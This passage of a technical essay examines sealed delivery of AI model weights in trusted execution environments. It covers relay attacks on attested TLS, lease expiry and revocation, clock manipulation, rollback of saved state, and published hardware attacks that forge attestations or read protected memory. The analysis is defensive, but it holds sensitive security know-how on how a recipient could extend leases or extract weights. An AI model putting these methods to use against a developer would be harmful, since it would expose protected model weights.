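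A company might sign software that weakens its own product's security because a government ordered it to. In February 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to create software that would let the FBI guess a locked iPhone's passcode without the usual limits. The FBI needed Apple's help because the phone would run only software that Apple had signed. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court decided whether the government could force Apple to sign such software.

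Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so the US government could try to compel both the CPU vendor and the GPU vendor. Sealing a model protects its developer least when the US government is the recipient.

Recipients outside the United States have the opposite worry, that the US government could use the vendor against them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which NVIDIA denied having installed. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) objected more mildly, in a statement quoted by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, that confidential computing alone can't provide digital sovereignty because customers still depend on other services such as key management.

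If a developer's key broker uses a verification service run by NVIDIA or Intel, that vendor can also approve a false attestation report or refuse a true one, and an outage or a sanctions order can stop a model from starting. The developer can reduce this dependence by running its own verifier, but it still needs the vendor's certificates, reference values and revocation lists.

NVIDIA also builds its own AI models, the Nemotron family, and has agreed to invest in developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. It may therefore compete with a developer that buys sealed delivery from it, or own part of that developer's rival. NVIDIA seems unlikely to steal a developer's weights, because it earns far more from selling chips than from its models, and getting caught would ruin its business of protecting other companies' models. Favouritism would be harder to detect than theft. For example, NVIDIA could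 approve firmware sooner for the configurations its partners use.

### Relay attacks on attested connections

Even if every vendor is honest, whoever checks an attestation needs to know that it came from the machine at the other end of the connection. In a relay attack, an impostor forwards the challenge to a genuine TEE and presents the TEE's evidence as its own.

Much of the recent work on this problem concerns attested TLS. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, begins with a handshake in which a client and a server agree on secret keys, the last of which encrypts the data. Attested TLS adds evidence from the server's TEE. Many implementations send this evidence during the handshake to avoid an extra exchange of messages.

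The chip signs a short field that software in the TEE can fill with any data, and designers use this field to bind the evidence to the connection. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) analysed seven choices for the field's contents and found that none prevented relaying. They used ProVerif, a program that looks for attacks in a mathematical model of a protocol.

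Their test asks whether the two ends share the same secret. Suppose the client accepts evidence $ev$ on a connection with secret $x$, and the genuine server issued $ev$ on a connection with secret $y$. A sound binding guarantees that

$$\text{Client}(ev, x) \land \text{Server}(ev, y) \Rightarrow x = y$$

At level 1, the secret is the result of the initial Diffie–Hellman exchange. At level 2 it is the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and at level 3 the key that encrypts the client's data. Only level 3 protects what the client sends afterwards. The August 2026 version of the draft by Sardar and colleagues gives these results:

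| What the chip signs | Who uses it | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta, originally | None |
| Client's attestation nonce | No known product | None |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the start of the handshake | No known product | 1 |
| Server's public key | No known product | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No known product | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, an industry prototype | None |
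| All three of the values in the previous two rows | An earlier IETF draft | 1 |

In March, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) had reported that no binding reached even level 1. In both versions, no binding reaches level 3. The researchers' fix reaches level 2, and they suspect that level 3 is impossible within the handshake because the server sends its evidence before the data key exists.

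Some of the seven failures are easier to exploit than others. If the chip signs only a nonce, an impostor can forward the nonce to a genuine TEE. If it also signs the server's public key, the impostor needs the matching private key, which normally stays inside the TEE. According to the public vulnerability record for Cocos AI, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker must first extract that key and could do so through physical access or side channels. Sardar and colleagues add that an attacker could also get the key through software bugs, or from systems that supply it from outside the TEE. The attack is serious, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, but against most of the affected products it requires obtaining the key first.

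Sardar and colleagues also compare this score with those of hardware attacks, some of which have no score, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. This comparison is misleading for sealed models because vendors exclude physical attacks from the protections they promise and may not score them.

Formal proofs about attestation can miss attacks. In an earlier conference abstract, Sardar recommended attestation inside the handshake because it was fast and its security had been formally verified. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) later found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an attacker could divert such a connection to a different server, and their own model still missed the relay attacks. Each proof covered only the properties that someone had thought to specify. An informal review also missed the relay attack, when the security firm Trail of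 Bits audited Meta's system.

### Whether relaying could unlock a sealed model

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet give a decryption key as an example of a secret a client might send over an attested connection. A developer that protected its key with only one of these seven bindings would leave the key exposed.

The key-release designs from OPAQUE and from Pattern Labs and Anthropic also protect against simple relaying. If a recipient relays the broker's challenge to an honest virtual machine, only that machine can read the reply, because the signed evidence includes the machine's transport key.

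In attested TLS, by contrast, the server's key pair only signs the handshake. The key that encrypts the data comes from a separate exchange, and an impostor with the stolen signing key can carry out that exchange in the server's place.

This protection depends on the broker checking the transport key and the evidence together. In a message about a draft on key binding, Reddy (2026) warns that checking evidence and private keys independently can allow relaying or key substitution. *Symbolic verification for device and application integrity remote attestation protocols on Android* reports a related flaw in Samsung's Knox V2, where a malicious app could use a relay to pass as an honest one. That case resembles sealed delivery because the paper aimed to protect an app's code on users' own phones.

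A recipient who stole the transport key could still read the broker's reply. But anyone able to read that key from the TEE's memory could probably also read the decryption key, which arrives moments later, so relaying the reply adds little to the damage. The exception is a transport key generated from bad random numbers, which an attacker might work out without breaking into the TEE.

This argument is informal. Sardar and colleagues modelled a client that checks a server's evidence and made no claims about other arrangements. In the *KBS Attestation Protocol*, which the Trustee key broker uses, the client instead runs inside the confidential virtual machine and sends evidence to the broker. *PRA-TLS* (2026) formally models attestation of a client, including relay attacks, but a developer of sealed models would need a similar analysis of its own key-release protocol.

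A more direct concern is that the recipient could run the model on a different genuine machine. Evidence that the right software is running on a real AMD chip doesn't show whose chip it is. The broker could release a key to an approved virtual machine in another country. The weights would stay secret, but the recipient would be running the model somewhere the developer hadn't agreed to. The developer can prevent this by listing the permitted chips in its release policy. Cocos AI's policy format already has a field for the chip's identity.

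### How vendors and standards groups responded

Cocos AI accepted the finding. Miladinovic and colleagues, who describe its design, maintain that the protocol is secure as long as the private key never leaves the TEE, but agree that its security shouldn't depend on that assumption alone. They plan to adopt the researchers' level 2 fix and explore attestation after the handshake, when the data key exists. Another vendor, Privasys, moved to attestation after the handshake in September 2026. Edgeless Systems published security advisories, but Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still listed its product and Meta's as vulnerable that month.

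One affected IETF proposal was withdrawn by its authors in July. The working group on attested connections has not settled when attestation should take place, and the IETF draft *Intra-vs-post* (2026) collects its members' opinions. Sardar and colleagues want attestation to happen only after the handshake. The group is also making formal verification part of its standards work, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

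Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, sees the flaw as a reason to use its own approach. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the researchers broke a protocol, not the hardware. He recommends verifying an enclave first, giving it a secret, and then using that secret to set up the connection, so that an impostor without the secret could not join. This is sound once the right enclave has the secret, but delivering the secret is itself a key release and needs the same binding between the attestation evidence and the transport key.

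## Whether expiry and revocation can be enforced inside the enclave

A developer may want to revoke access to a model after delivering the key to the right machine, for example because the recipient has stopped paying, a sanctions order has arrived, or someone has found that the model helps with something dangerous. Revocation can mean refusing a new key, ending a running session, or making the stored files useless, and these differ a lot in difficulty.

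Refusing a new key is easy if the developer controls the broker, but it has no effect on a model that is already running.

Ending a running session is harder, because the recipient controls the network and can discard any stop command. The TEE therefore has to shut down on its own if its lease expires before a renewal arrives.

The developer can make the encrypted weights useless, even if the recipient keeps them, by deleting every copy of the wrapping key (the key that encrypts the decryption key), including backups. This fails if a TEE has saved the decryption key on the recipient's disk so that it can restart without a network. If every recipient's files use the same decryption key, a leak from any recipient would also unlock the files of those whose wrapping keys had been deleted. Encrypting the weights with a different key for each recipient avoids this.

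### Renewing a lease

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest includes leases. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the protected program must renew its permission at set intervals, and if that permission lapses, it must stop serving and wipe its key.

Each renewal should repeat the attestation. Otherwise, a machine could keep renewing after the chip vendor had revoked its certificate. Repeated attestation can still miss a break-in, because the measurement describes the software loaded at launch and doesn't change if an attacker later takes over that software.

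The Agentic AI Foundation article warns that a Python program can mark a lease as expired without clearing the key from memory. Clearing the key also leaves the unencrypted weights in the GPU's memory. Shutting down the virtual machine and resetting the GPU is more dependable than wiping the key. The shutdown destroys the temporary key that encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and the reset clears the GPU's memory.

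However, the recipient's host software controls whether the virtual machine runs. Gu and colleagues note that neither CPU nor GPU confidential computing guarantees availability. A recipient could pause the virtual machine a minute before the lease expires, so the code that wipes the key never runs. The paused model can't answer anything, but its weights stay in protected memory as long as the server has power, and the recipient can wait for someone to discover a vulnerability that exposes them. A lease can't prevent this and can only ensure that the model is useless when it resumes, which requires the program to check the time before every answer.

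### Telling the time on someone else's machine

An ordinary computer gets the date from a clock on its motherboard or from a server on the internet. Its owner can reset the clock and delay the server's messages. The processor also has a counter that rises at a fixed rate, which shows how much time has passed but not the date. On many systems the operating system or hypervisor can change the counter too.

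A time server can sign its replies and include a nonce from the TEE, which rules out forged and replayed replies but not late ones. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trusted clocks, points out that a TEE's network traffic passes through an untrusted driver, which can delay it for any length of time. If the server signs a reply at noon and the recipient holds it until three o'clock, the TEE will accept noon as the current time.

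NTP, the standard protocol for setting clocks over a network, tries to correct for delay. The TEE records when it sends a request ($T_1$) and receives the reply ($T_4$), and the server records when it receives the request ($T_2$) and replies ($T_3$). The estimated error of the TEE's clock is

$$\theta = \frac{(T_2 - T_1) + (T_3 - T_4)}{2}$$

The estimate assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If the recipient delays only the reply by $d$, the TEE sets its clock $d/2$ behind the true time.

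A lease can avoid most of this difficulty. If the TEE starts counting its 24 hours when it sends the renewal request, rather than when the reply arrives, any delay shortens the recipient's own lease. The TEE then needs only a count of elapsed time that the recipient can't slow down, not the date.

Intel once offered a service for SGX that it described as supplying trusted time and a monotonic counter (a number that can only go up). One suggested use was calculating how long a secret should stay valid. But Intel never offered the service on server hardware, and removed it from all Linux systems with version 2.9 of the SGX software kit. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) dates the end of trusted time to 2020. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming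 Interfaces* suggests getting the time from elsewhere through the untrusted part of the application, which for a sealed model means relying on the recipient to supply it. The counter is still available on Windows, but Intel (2026) expects to stop updating the Windows version by the end of this year.

Newer SGX enclaves can read the processor's counter directly, but the operating system can still interrupt an enclave, and the counter may have changed by the time the enclave resumes. The Triad protocol deals with this by having a group of enclaves check the time with one another and with a server. Each enclave measures how fast its counter runs by asking the server to wait a moment before replying.

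Bettinger and colleagues built their own version of Triad, with waits of zero and one second, and found that an attacker could distort this measurement. If the recipient delays only the one-second replies, by a further second, the enclave counts twice as many ticks as it should and overestimates its counter's speed by a factor of two. Its clock then runs at half speed, so a 24-hour lease lasts 48 hours. They also found that a clock made to run fast would move the clocks of honest machines forward too, ending their leases early.

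*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes the same group's improved protocol, which measures the counter over a longer period and doesn't let machines adjust their clocks to match each other. It works as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines. The recipient of a sealed model normally controls all of them, so some of the machines would have to belong to someone else.

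Separate hardware clocks have their own weaknesses. Bettinger and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can misconfigure the clock in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers, to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. With the clock 32.5% slow, a 24-hour lease would last $24 / 0.675 \approx 35.6$ hours. ARM's TrustZone has a secure timer, but *SoK* notes that researchers regularly find flaws in the software that protects it.

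Confidential virtual machines protect the time counter much better. Intel TDX detects a hypervisor's attempt to shift the counter and raises an error when the virtual machine tries to resume. AMD's SecureTSC feature gives each virtual machine a steadily rising counter that the hypervisor can't alter. Large sealed models run in confidential virtual machines, so a software attacker probably can't extend a lease while the machine stays on, provided the developer's image refuses to run without these protections. An attacker with physical access might still try slowing the oscillator that sets the counter's pace.

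Ordinary clock error is too small to matter for expiry. Bettinger and colleagues measured errors of around 110 parts per million in Triad without any attack, which is far more than the NTP standard allows but still less than ten seconds a day.

The remaining weakness is that a restart resets the processor's counter. A TEE that restarts without contacting the developer then has to read the start time of its lease from a record on the recipient's disk.

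### Restoring an old file

A TEE protects a program while it runs. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman) explains that once the power is off, someone can replace the program's saved state with an older version without the program detecting the change. Encryption stops the recipient from reading the saved state and an authentication tag stops them from altering it, but neither shows whether it is the latest version.

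Suppose a developer licenses a sealed model for 1,000 answers on a machine with no network connection.

1. The TEE saves a file recording that 1,000 answers remain. It encrypts and tags the file with a key that only this TEE can derive.
2. The recipient copies the file without being able to read it.
3. The recipient uses all 1,000 answers. The TEE updates the file to zero and refuses further prompts.
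4. The recipient shuts down the machine, replaces the file with the copy, and restarts.
5. The TEE checks the tag, which is genuine because the TEE made it, and offers another 1,000 answers.

The recipient can repeat this rollback indefinitely, and can also use it to restore the start time of an old lease or a revocation list from before the vendor added the recipient's chip. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an Internet-Draft, lists replay and rollback among the ways to get past limits on what people can extract from a model.

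A recipient could also start two virtual machines from the same file and use the same allowance of 1,000 answers twice. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) combines rollback detection with leases that control how many copies of a program can run.

Rollback doesn't help much against a model that has to fetch its key from the developer at every start, because the broker keeps the count and restoring an old disk brings back only encrypted files. It is mainly a problem for machines that can restart offline.

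### Counters that cannot go down

The usual defence is a monotonic counter in hardware. The TEE raises the counter each time it saves and writes the new value $c$ into the file. At startup it reads the hardware's value $C$ and accepts the file only if

$$c = C$$

In the example, the recipient's copy contains the value 1. After 1,000 answers the hardware counter is at 1,001, so the TEE rejects the copy.

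If the power fails after the counter is raised but before the file is saved, the counter no longer matches the value in the file, and the TEE rejects an honest recipient's file. Memoir, a system that Bryan Parno and colleagues published in 2011, recovers by repeating the interrupted request from the last saved state. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, by Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, points out that this requires operations that always give the same result. Replay therefore works for subtracting one from a usage count but not for generating text with random sampling.

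Hardware counters are also slow. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) cites measurements of 4 to 17 increments per second for SGX's counters and reports 13 in its own test. A busy server may answer more prompts per second than that, but it could increment the counter once per 1,000 answers and count the whole batch as used if it restarts.

Counters can wear out too. *CRISP* (2024) describes SGX's counters as impractical and a TPM's as short-lived, and prefers a protected area in a common type of flash memory. Fuse-based counters are worse, because every increment permanently burns a fuse. Trusted Firmware calculates that counting to about a thousand takes 1,024 bits of fuses. A lease renewed hourly, at one fuse per renewal, would need 8,760 fuses a year. Fuses are better suited to recording firmware versions, which rarely change.

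Researchers have therefore tried keeping the latest version number on several machines. In *ROTE* (2017), enclaves on different computers hold counters for one another. *Nimble*, a cloud service built by Angel, Basu and colleagues, keeps a ledger that programs can add to but not rewrite. It copies the small trusted program behind the ledger to several TEEs. *Rollbaccine* (2025) replicates the disk's contents from below the file system, so existing applications need no changes.

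| System | What remembers the latest state | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| SGX counters | The recipient's own processor platform | At most 4–17 increments per second |
| *ROTE* | Enclaves on several machines | 1–2 milliseconds per update on a fast network |
| Brandenburger and colleagues' protocol | The users' computers | Throughput falls to 72–98% of normal |
| *Rollbaccine* | Another machine with a copy of the disk | Up to 19% in most tests |

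These delays are small for a language model, which may take seconds to answer. The 1–2 millisecond delay that Matetic reported when presenting ROTE would be unnoticeable.

Replicated counters are safe for sealed models only if at least some of the participating machines are out of the recipient's reach. According to *ROTE*, the only way to defeat its system is to reset every participating machine to its initial state. That would be very hard across a public cloud, but a recipient who owns every machine can do it quickly. Brandenburger and colleagues' protocol relies on the memory of the program's users, who in this case are the recipient's employees. A server that can contact outside machines over a network could usually contact the developer's key broker instead, so it has little need for replicated counters, and an isolated server can't use them safely.

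Strict rollback protection also makes repairs difficult. If a disk fails and the recipient restores last night's backup, the TEE can't distinguish this from an attack. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes allowing rollbacks but making them auditable. A hardware counter is also tied to one machine, and Brandenburger and colleagues note that moving a program to another server requires help from a trusted party. For a sealed model, that party would probably be the developer.

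### Revoking a chip or its firmware

Sometimes the developer has no complaint about the recipient but no longer trusts the hardware. If one chip's attestation key leaks, the hardware vendor can revoke that chip's certificate. If the vendor finds a firmware flaw, it can release a fix with a higher security version number. Intel (2021) explains that SGX attestation identifies the version of every trusted component, including the processor's microcode, so a developer can refuse keys to machines below a chosen version.

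Raising the minimum version affects every recipient that hasn't installed the update, including careful ones waiting for a maintenance window. If the new minimum takes effect before they have had time to update, they lose the model at the next renewal.

Neither kind of revocation works until the broker receives notice of it. Intel publishes revocation lists and version information for SGX and TDX, and the developer's verifier has to download them. If it downloads them weekly and leases last 24 hours, a revoked chip could keep running the model for up to eight days after Intel publishes the revocation. The total exposure also includes the time before anyone notices the leaked key.

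Vendors can also withdraw an entire attestation method. Intel has removed its older EPID scheme from the SGX software for Linux. A sealed model that depended on EPID would need an update from its developer, which might no longer exist.

### The price of working offline

Suppose a bank renews a 24-hour lease at 9 a.m. on Monday and the developer revokes the bank's permission at 10 a.m. The bank can keep using the model until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 23 hours after the revocation. If the developer had allowed 30 days offline instead, the bank could keep using it for 29 days and 23 hours after the revocation.

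A machine can renew its lease before it runs out, so that a short outage doesn't stop the model. If a lease lasts $L$ and the machine renews it at intervals of $I$, the model can run for up to $L$ after a revocation, and an outage can last at least $L - I$ before the model stops.

| Lease | Renewal interval | Longest use after revocation | Outage it always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 45 minutes |
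| 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 30 days | 1 day | 30 days | 29 days |
| No expiry | Never | Unlimited | Any |

Renewing early increases the average time a machine can keep running after a revocation, but not the maximum. If a revocation comes at a random moment, a machine that renews its 24-hour lease only at the end has 12 hours left on average, and one that renews every hour has 23.5. For most customers, the longer delay seems acceptable because early renewal lets the machine keep running through a day without the network.

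No lease length allows both quick recall and long offline operation. An air-gapped machine, one with no network connection, can still renew its lease if a technician carries its attestation evidence out on a USB stick and brings back a signed reply. This might be bearable once a month, but not every hour. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the customers most likely to insist on an air gap, and also the best able to attack the hardware. A developer that wants to be able to recall its most capable model should probably not offer them long offline leases.

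The right expiry period depends on why the developer might want to revoke access. A month is short enough for a payment dispute, but even 24 hours is a long time if researchers discover that the model gives useful help with biological weapons.

### Where revocation comes too late

Revocation works only while the TEE is intact. If the recipient has extracted the weights, they can run the model on an ordinary computer without any lease check.

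Expiry and revocation can't recall answers the model has already given. A server that produced 20 answers a second could generate about 52 million during a 30-day offline lease, and the recipient could keep them all and use them to train another model. The developer could cap the number of answers, but on an offline machine the count needs protection from rollback.

An attacker who knows a chip's attestation key can forge each renewal. Worse, they can request the decryption key on behalf of a TEE that doesn't exist and then read the weights. The vendor can revoke the chip once it finds out, but one successful request before then is enough to expose the weights.

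Revocation helps against attacks that nobody has discovered yet. If the developer deletes the wrapping key and the recipient has kept neither a saved decryption key nor a paused virtual machine, a flaw found next year won't let the recipient decrypt the old files. Short leases and regular key deletion are therefore worth having, even though they can't stop a recipient who can already break the TEE.

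### Recipients who did nothing wrong

Expiry and revocation make a model less dependable for an honest recipient. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* argues that local models keep working when a vendor's service goes down. A leased model does so only until its lease runs out. The paper proposes a single-device licence with no expiry date or means of recall, which gives the recipient independence but leaves the developer unable to end the recipient's access.

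A developer that goes bankrupt may stop running its broker, and every model it has leased would then stop working, including those already paid for. Similarly, when Microsoft closed its e-book store in 2019, it switched off the system that authorised the books, and customers could no longer open the ones they had bought. Microsoft gave refunds, but a bankrupt developer may be unable to.

A government can also force a vendor to withdraw access. In October 2019 Adobe told its customers in Venezuela that it would deactivate their accounts to comply with a US executive order. Before the deadline it received a licence to continue serving them, but the customers had no say in either decision. A foreign hospital or ministry that depends on a sealed model could lose access in the same way.

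Part of the remedy is to let someone other than the developer keep the model running. In OPAQUE's scheme, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a custodian signs the release policy jointly with the developer and operates the key-release service. A custodian independent of both sides could keep renewing leases if the developer went bankrupt, or refuse to cut off a customer without the notice the contract requires. It could renew a running session without being able to decrypt the weights. But to restart a model after a power cut, it would need the ability to release the decryption key, which creates another place from which the key could be stolen.

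A court could order a developer to restore access, but probably not before a 24-hour lease ran out. A hospital that relies on a sealed model should keep a backup model ready, even a weaker open-weight one, and test switching to it while the lease is still valid.

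## Attack experiments by software alone

Leases and revocation work only while the TEE keeps the recipient out. For about a decade, researchers have tested TEEs against the software attacker, who controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware but doesn't open the machine. They have broken Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP repeatedly, and Intel's TDX in part. The worst attacks for a sealed model let the recipient read protected memory or forge an attestation, because either can expose the weights.

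### How an isolated program leaks

A TEE stops outside programs from directly reading a protected program's memory, but they still share hardware with it. Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. When the protected program loads something into a shared cache, it pushes out other data. If that data belonged to an outside program, that program may detect that its next access takes longer. This reveals which addresses the protected program used, but not what they contained.

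Speculative execution can also reveal the contents. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. An attack succeeds when the discarded work involved data that the attacker was not allowed to read.

The operating system manages an SGX enclave's memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. If it blocks access to a page, the enclave's next use of that page causes an error called a page fault, so the system can see which pages the enclave uses and in what order. Power readings can also reveal information, because a processor uses slightly different amounts of energy for different data, and many processors report their energy use to software.

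Even encrypted memory can leak. AMD's scheme encrypts a 16-byte block of data $P$ at address $a$ as

$$C = E_K(P \oplus T(a)) \oplus T(a)$$

where $E_K$ is encryption with a secret key and $T(a)$ is a value calculated from the address. Unlike the AES-GCM messages sent to the GPU, this contains no number that changes each time. If the same data returns to the same address, so does the same ciphertext. A hypervisor that can read the encrypted memory can therefore see when a value repeats, without decrypting it. Peng, Li and Zhang, in *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, attribute several kinds of attack to design flaws in hardware memory encryption.

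Neural networks leak less through caches and page faults than much other software. A layer usually performs the same multiplications in the same order whatever its weights are, so most cache attacks on neural networks have recovered the architecture but not the weights. Exceptions include some common activation functions (the simple functions applied between layers), whose memory accesses depend on their inputs.

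### The SGX record, 2018 to 2023

The attacks on SGX are now mostly of historical interest, because large sealed models run in confidential virtual machines and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX. But TDX still relies on SGX enclaves to sign its attestations, and the SGX record is long enough to show how repairs work in practice.

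Foreshadow, published in August 2018, used speculative execution to read enclave memory through the processor's innermost cache. Intel's own enclaves, including the one that signs attestations, ran on the same hardware. The researchers extracted the signing enclave's key and could then sign false reports for software that wasn't in an enclave.

| Attack and publication date | What researchers obtained | Attestation keys? | Repair | Time from private report to publication |
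|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, August 2018 | Enclave memory | Yes | Microcode that clears the cache, and renewed keys | 7 months |
| Plundervolt, December 2019 | Encryption keys, by lowering the voltage until the processor made errors | No | Microcode and BIOS updates that lock the voltage control | 6 months |
| SGAxe, June 2020 | Enclave memory, through speculative execution | Yes | Microcode and renewed keys | The underlying flaw was already public |
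| PLATYPUS, November 2020 | An RSA key, from energy readings | No | Microcode that makes the readings less precise | 12 months |
| ÆPIC Leak, August 2022 | Encryption keys, within seconds | Yes | Microcode and new SGX software | 8 months |
| Downfall, August 2023 | Data from enclaves and other programs, through speculative execution | Exposed in principle | Microcode | 12 months |

SGAxe worked on fully updated machines. The flaw behind it had been public since January 2020, but Intel's microcode fix came only in June.

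Repairs took longer still to reach machines in use. SGX machines usually received new microcode through a BIOS update, which the server's manufacturer had to release and the owner had to install. Intel therefore waited before marking unpatched machines as out of date in its attestation service. In *SGX.Fail* (2022), van Schaik and colleagues found that machines vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak could still pass as trustworthy months after the attack was published. A developer that relied on Intel's attestation service during those months would have released keys to machines with a publicly known flaw.

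### Attacks on confidential virtual machines

In November 2023 CacheWarp became the first known software attack to break the integrity of SEV-SNP. In the attack, the hypervisor discarded recent cached changes before they reached main memory, so the protected program continued with older values. The researchers recovered an RSA key and logged in to a virtual machine without the password. AMD fixed the flaw with a microcode update.

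Google's researchers found a more basic weakness, made public in February 2025. AMD processors are supposed to accept new microcode only if AMD has signed it, but the signature check used an insecure hash function, so anyone with administrator rights on the host could load their own microcode. The researchers demonstrated this by making the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. Like the Zen 5 random-number flaw, this might let a recipient guess a sealed model's transport key. AMD gave manufacturers a fix about 12 weeks after Google's report, and a developer can use attestation to check that it is installed.

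In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues changed the pointer that a protected program uses to find its temporary data and its next instructions. The attack needs simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, so a developer can refuse machines that leave it on. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers reconstructed an RSA key, bypassed password checks and ran code in the virtual machine's kernel. A sealed model's image has no remote login, so bypassing a password gains an attacker little, but code running in the kernel could copy the weights.

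SecurityWeek considers real attacks of this kind unlikely, because the attacker usually needs privileged control of the host, such as a rogue employee of a cloud provider would have. This reassures a cloud customer but not the developer of a sealed model, because the recipient has this control from the start.

Researchers have published less about TDX. In 2024, TDXdown followed a protected virtual machine's execution step by step, despite Intel's built-in countermeasure. In 2026, TDXRay reconstructed users' prompts to a language model word for word by monitoring, from the host, which parts of memory the model's tokenizer used as it turned words into numbers. For a sealed model, this mainly endangers the recipient, whose prompts an intruder could read. The recipient learns nothing about the weights by reconstructing its own prompts.

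The latest TDX flaws are more serious. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November, including critical ones in TDX software, and that some fixes were still pending. One flaw, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, affects the component that moves a running virtual machine to another server. *CVE-2026-44685* (OffSeq, 2026) describes it as a way to bypass authentication by spoofing. An attacker who could pose as the destination server might receive the weights. A sealed model rarely needs to move while running, so the developer can refuse to run it on virtual machines that allow migration.

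### Fabricked and the attacks that followed

The most damaging recent attacks exploit the way AMD's processors are built. An EPYC server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. A security co-processor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), uses this network to set up a table in main memory that records each page's owner and write permissions. Without a correct table, SEV-SNP can't stop the hypervisor from altering protected memory.

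The motherboard's firmware, which AMD treats as untrusted, configures part of the network. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde changed the routing so that the PSP's writes to the table never reached memory. The PSP finished without detecting the lost writes, and the hypervisor kept control of the table.

The researchers used this to replace the measurement of a malicious virtual machine with that of a harmless one, and the PSP signed the false value every time. They also used it to switch on a debugging mode in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, which let them read and change all its memory. Each try had a 50% chance of success and the virtual machine couldn't detect failures, so they repeated it until it worked. Over 1,006 experiments, this attack took an average of 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds.

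For a sealed model, the forged measurement matters most, because the recipient could run a program that prints the decryption key while the attestation describes the developer's approved image. Binding the evidence to a transport key wouldn't help, because the recipient's own program would have created that key. The recipient also wouldn't need to steal the attestation key, since the genuine PSP signs the report. Schlüter and colleagues did not test a key broker, but a broker would receive no evidence that distinguishes this report from one with a correct measurement.

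Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, but Schlüter and colleagues used a commercial board that accepted modified firmware, and a recipient could buy one too. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of only 5.9, partly because the attacker needs administrator rights, which every recipient has.

Fabricked was not the first attack on this table. According to *RMPocalypse* (2025), a single 8-byte write during startup was enough to compromise it on every generation of AMD processor with SEV-SNP. It was also not the last:

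- Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BreakFAST*, tricked the PSP into changing the settings of other parts of the chip on the hypervisor's behalf. They forged attestations and switched on debugging, with a 100% success rate.
- Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, made the PSP work from out-of-date memory while the rest of the processor saw newer values. This gave them read and write access to a virtual machine that had passed attestation.
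- *Mior* (2026) presents an attack that redirects the PSP's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. In tests reported in The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), all 1,000 attempts to reach a virtual machine's memory succeeded.

These are separate flaws, so fixing one doesn't fix the others. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from the team behind Fabricked, argues that the network's settings are spread over dozens of interacting components, too many to test exhaustively. More flaws of this kind therefore seem likely.

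*SKYFALL*, published in the same week as Mior, describes a speculative-execution attack of the same name that exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for a group of flaws disclosed in July 2025. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine whose kernel they had modified to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. According to The Hacker News, they believe a real attacker could instead step through the program until the key appeared.

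| Attack | Made public | What it gave the researchers | AMD generations confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | Forged attestations, memory access | Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Forged attestations, memory access | Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | May 2026 | Forged attestations, memory access | Zen 4 and 5 |
| Staleus | August 2026 | Memory access | Zen 4 and 5 |
| Mior | November 2026 | Forged attestations, memory access | Zen 5 |
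| Skyfall | November 2026 | Register contents, including a disk key | Not broken down by generation |

The shorter list for TDX doesn't show that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered testing Intel's equivalent of Infinity Fabric but gave up because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes much of its firmware's source code, which made the PSP easier to study. Google's Project Zero examined whether malicious motherboard firmware could compromise TDX and found no weakness, but it too complained about missing specifications and source code.

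### Experiments on the weights themselves

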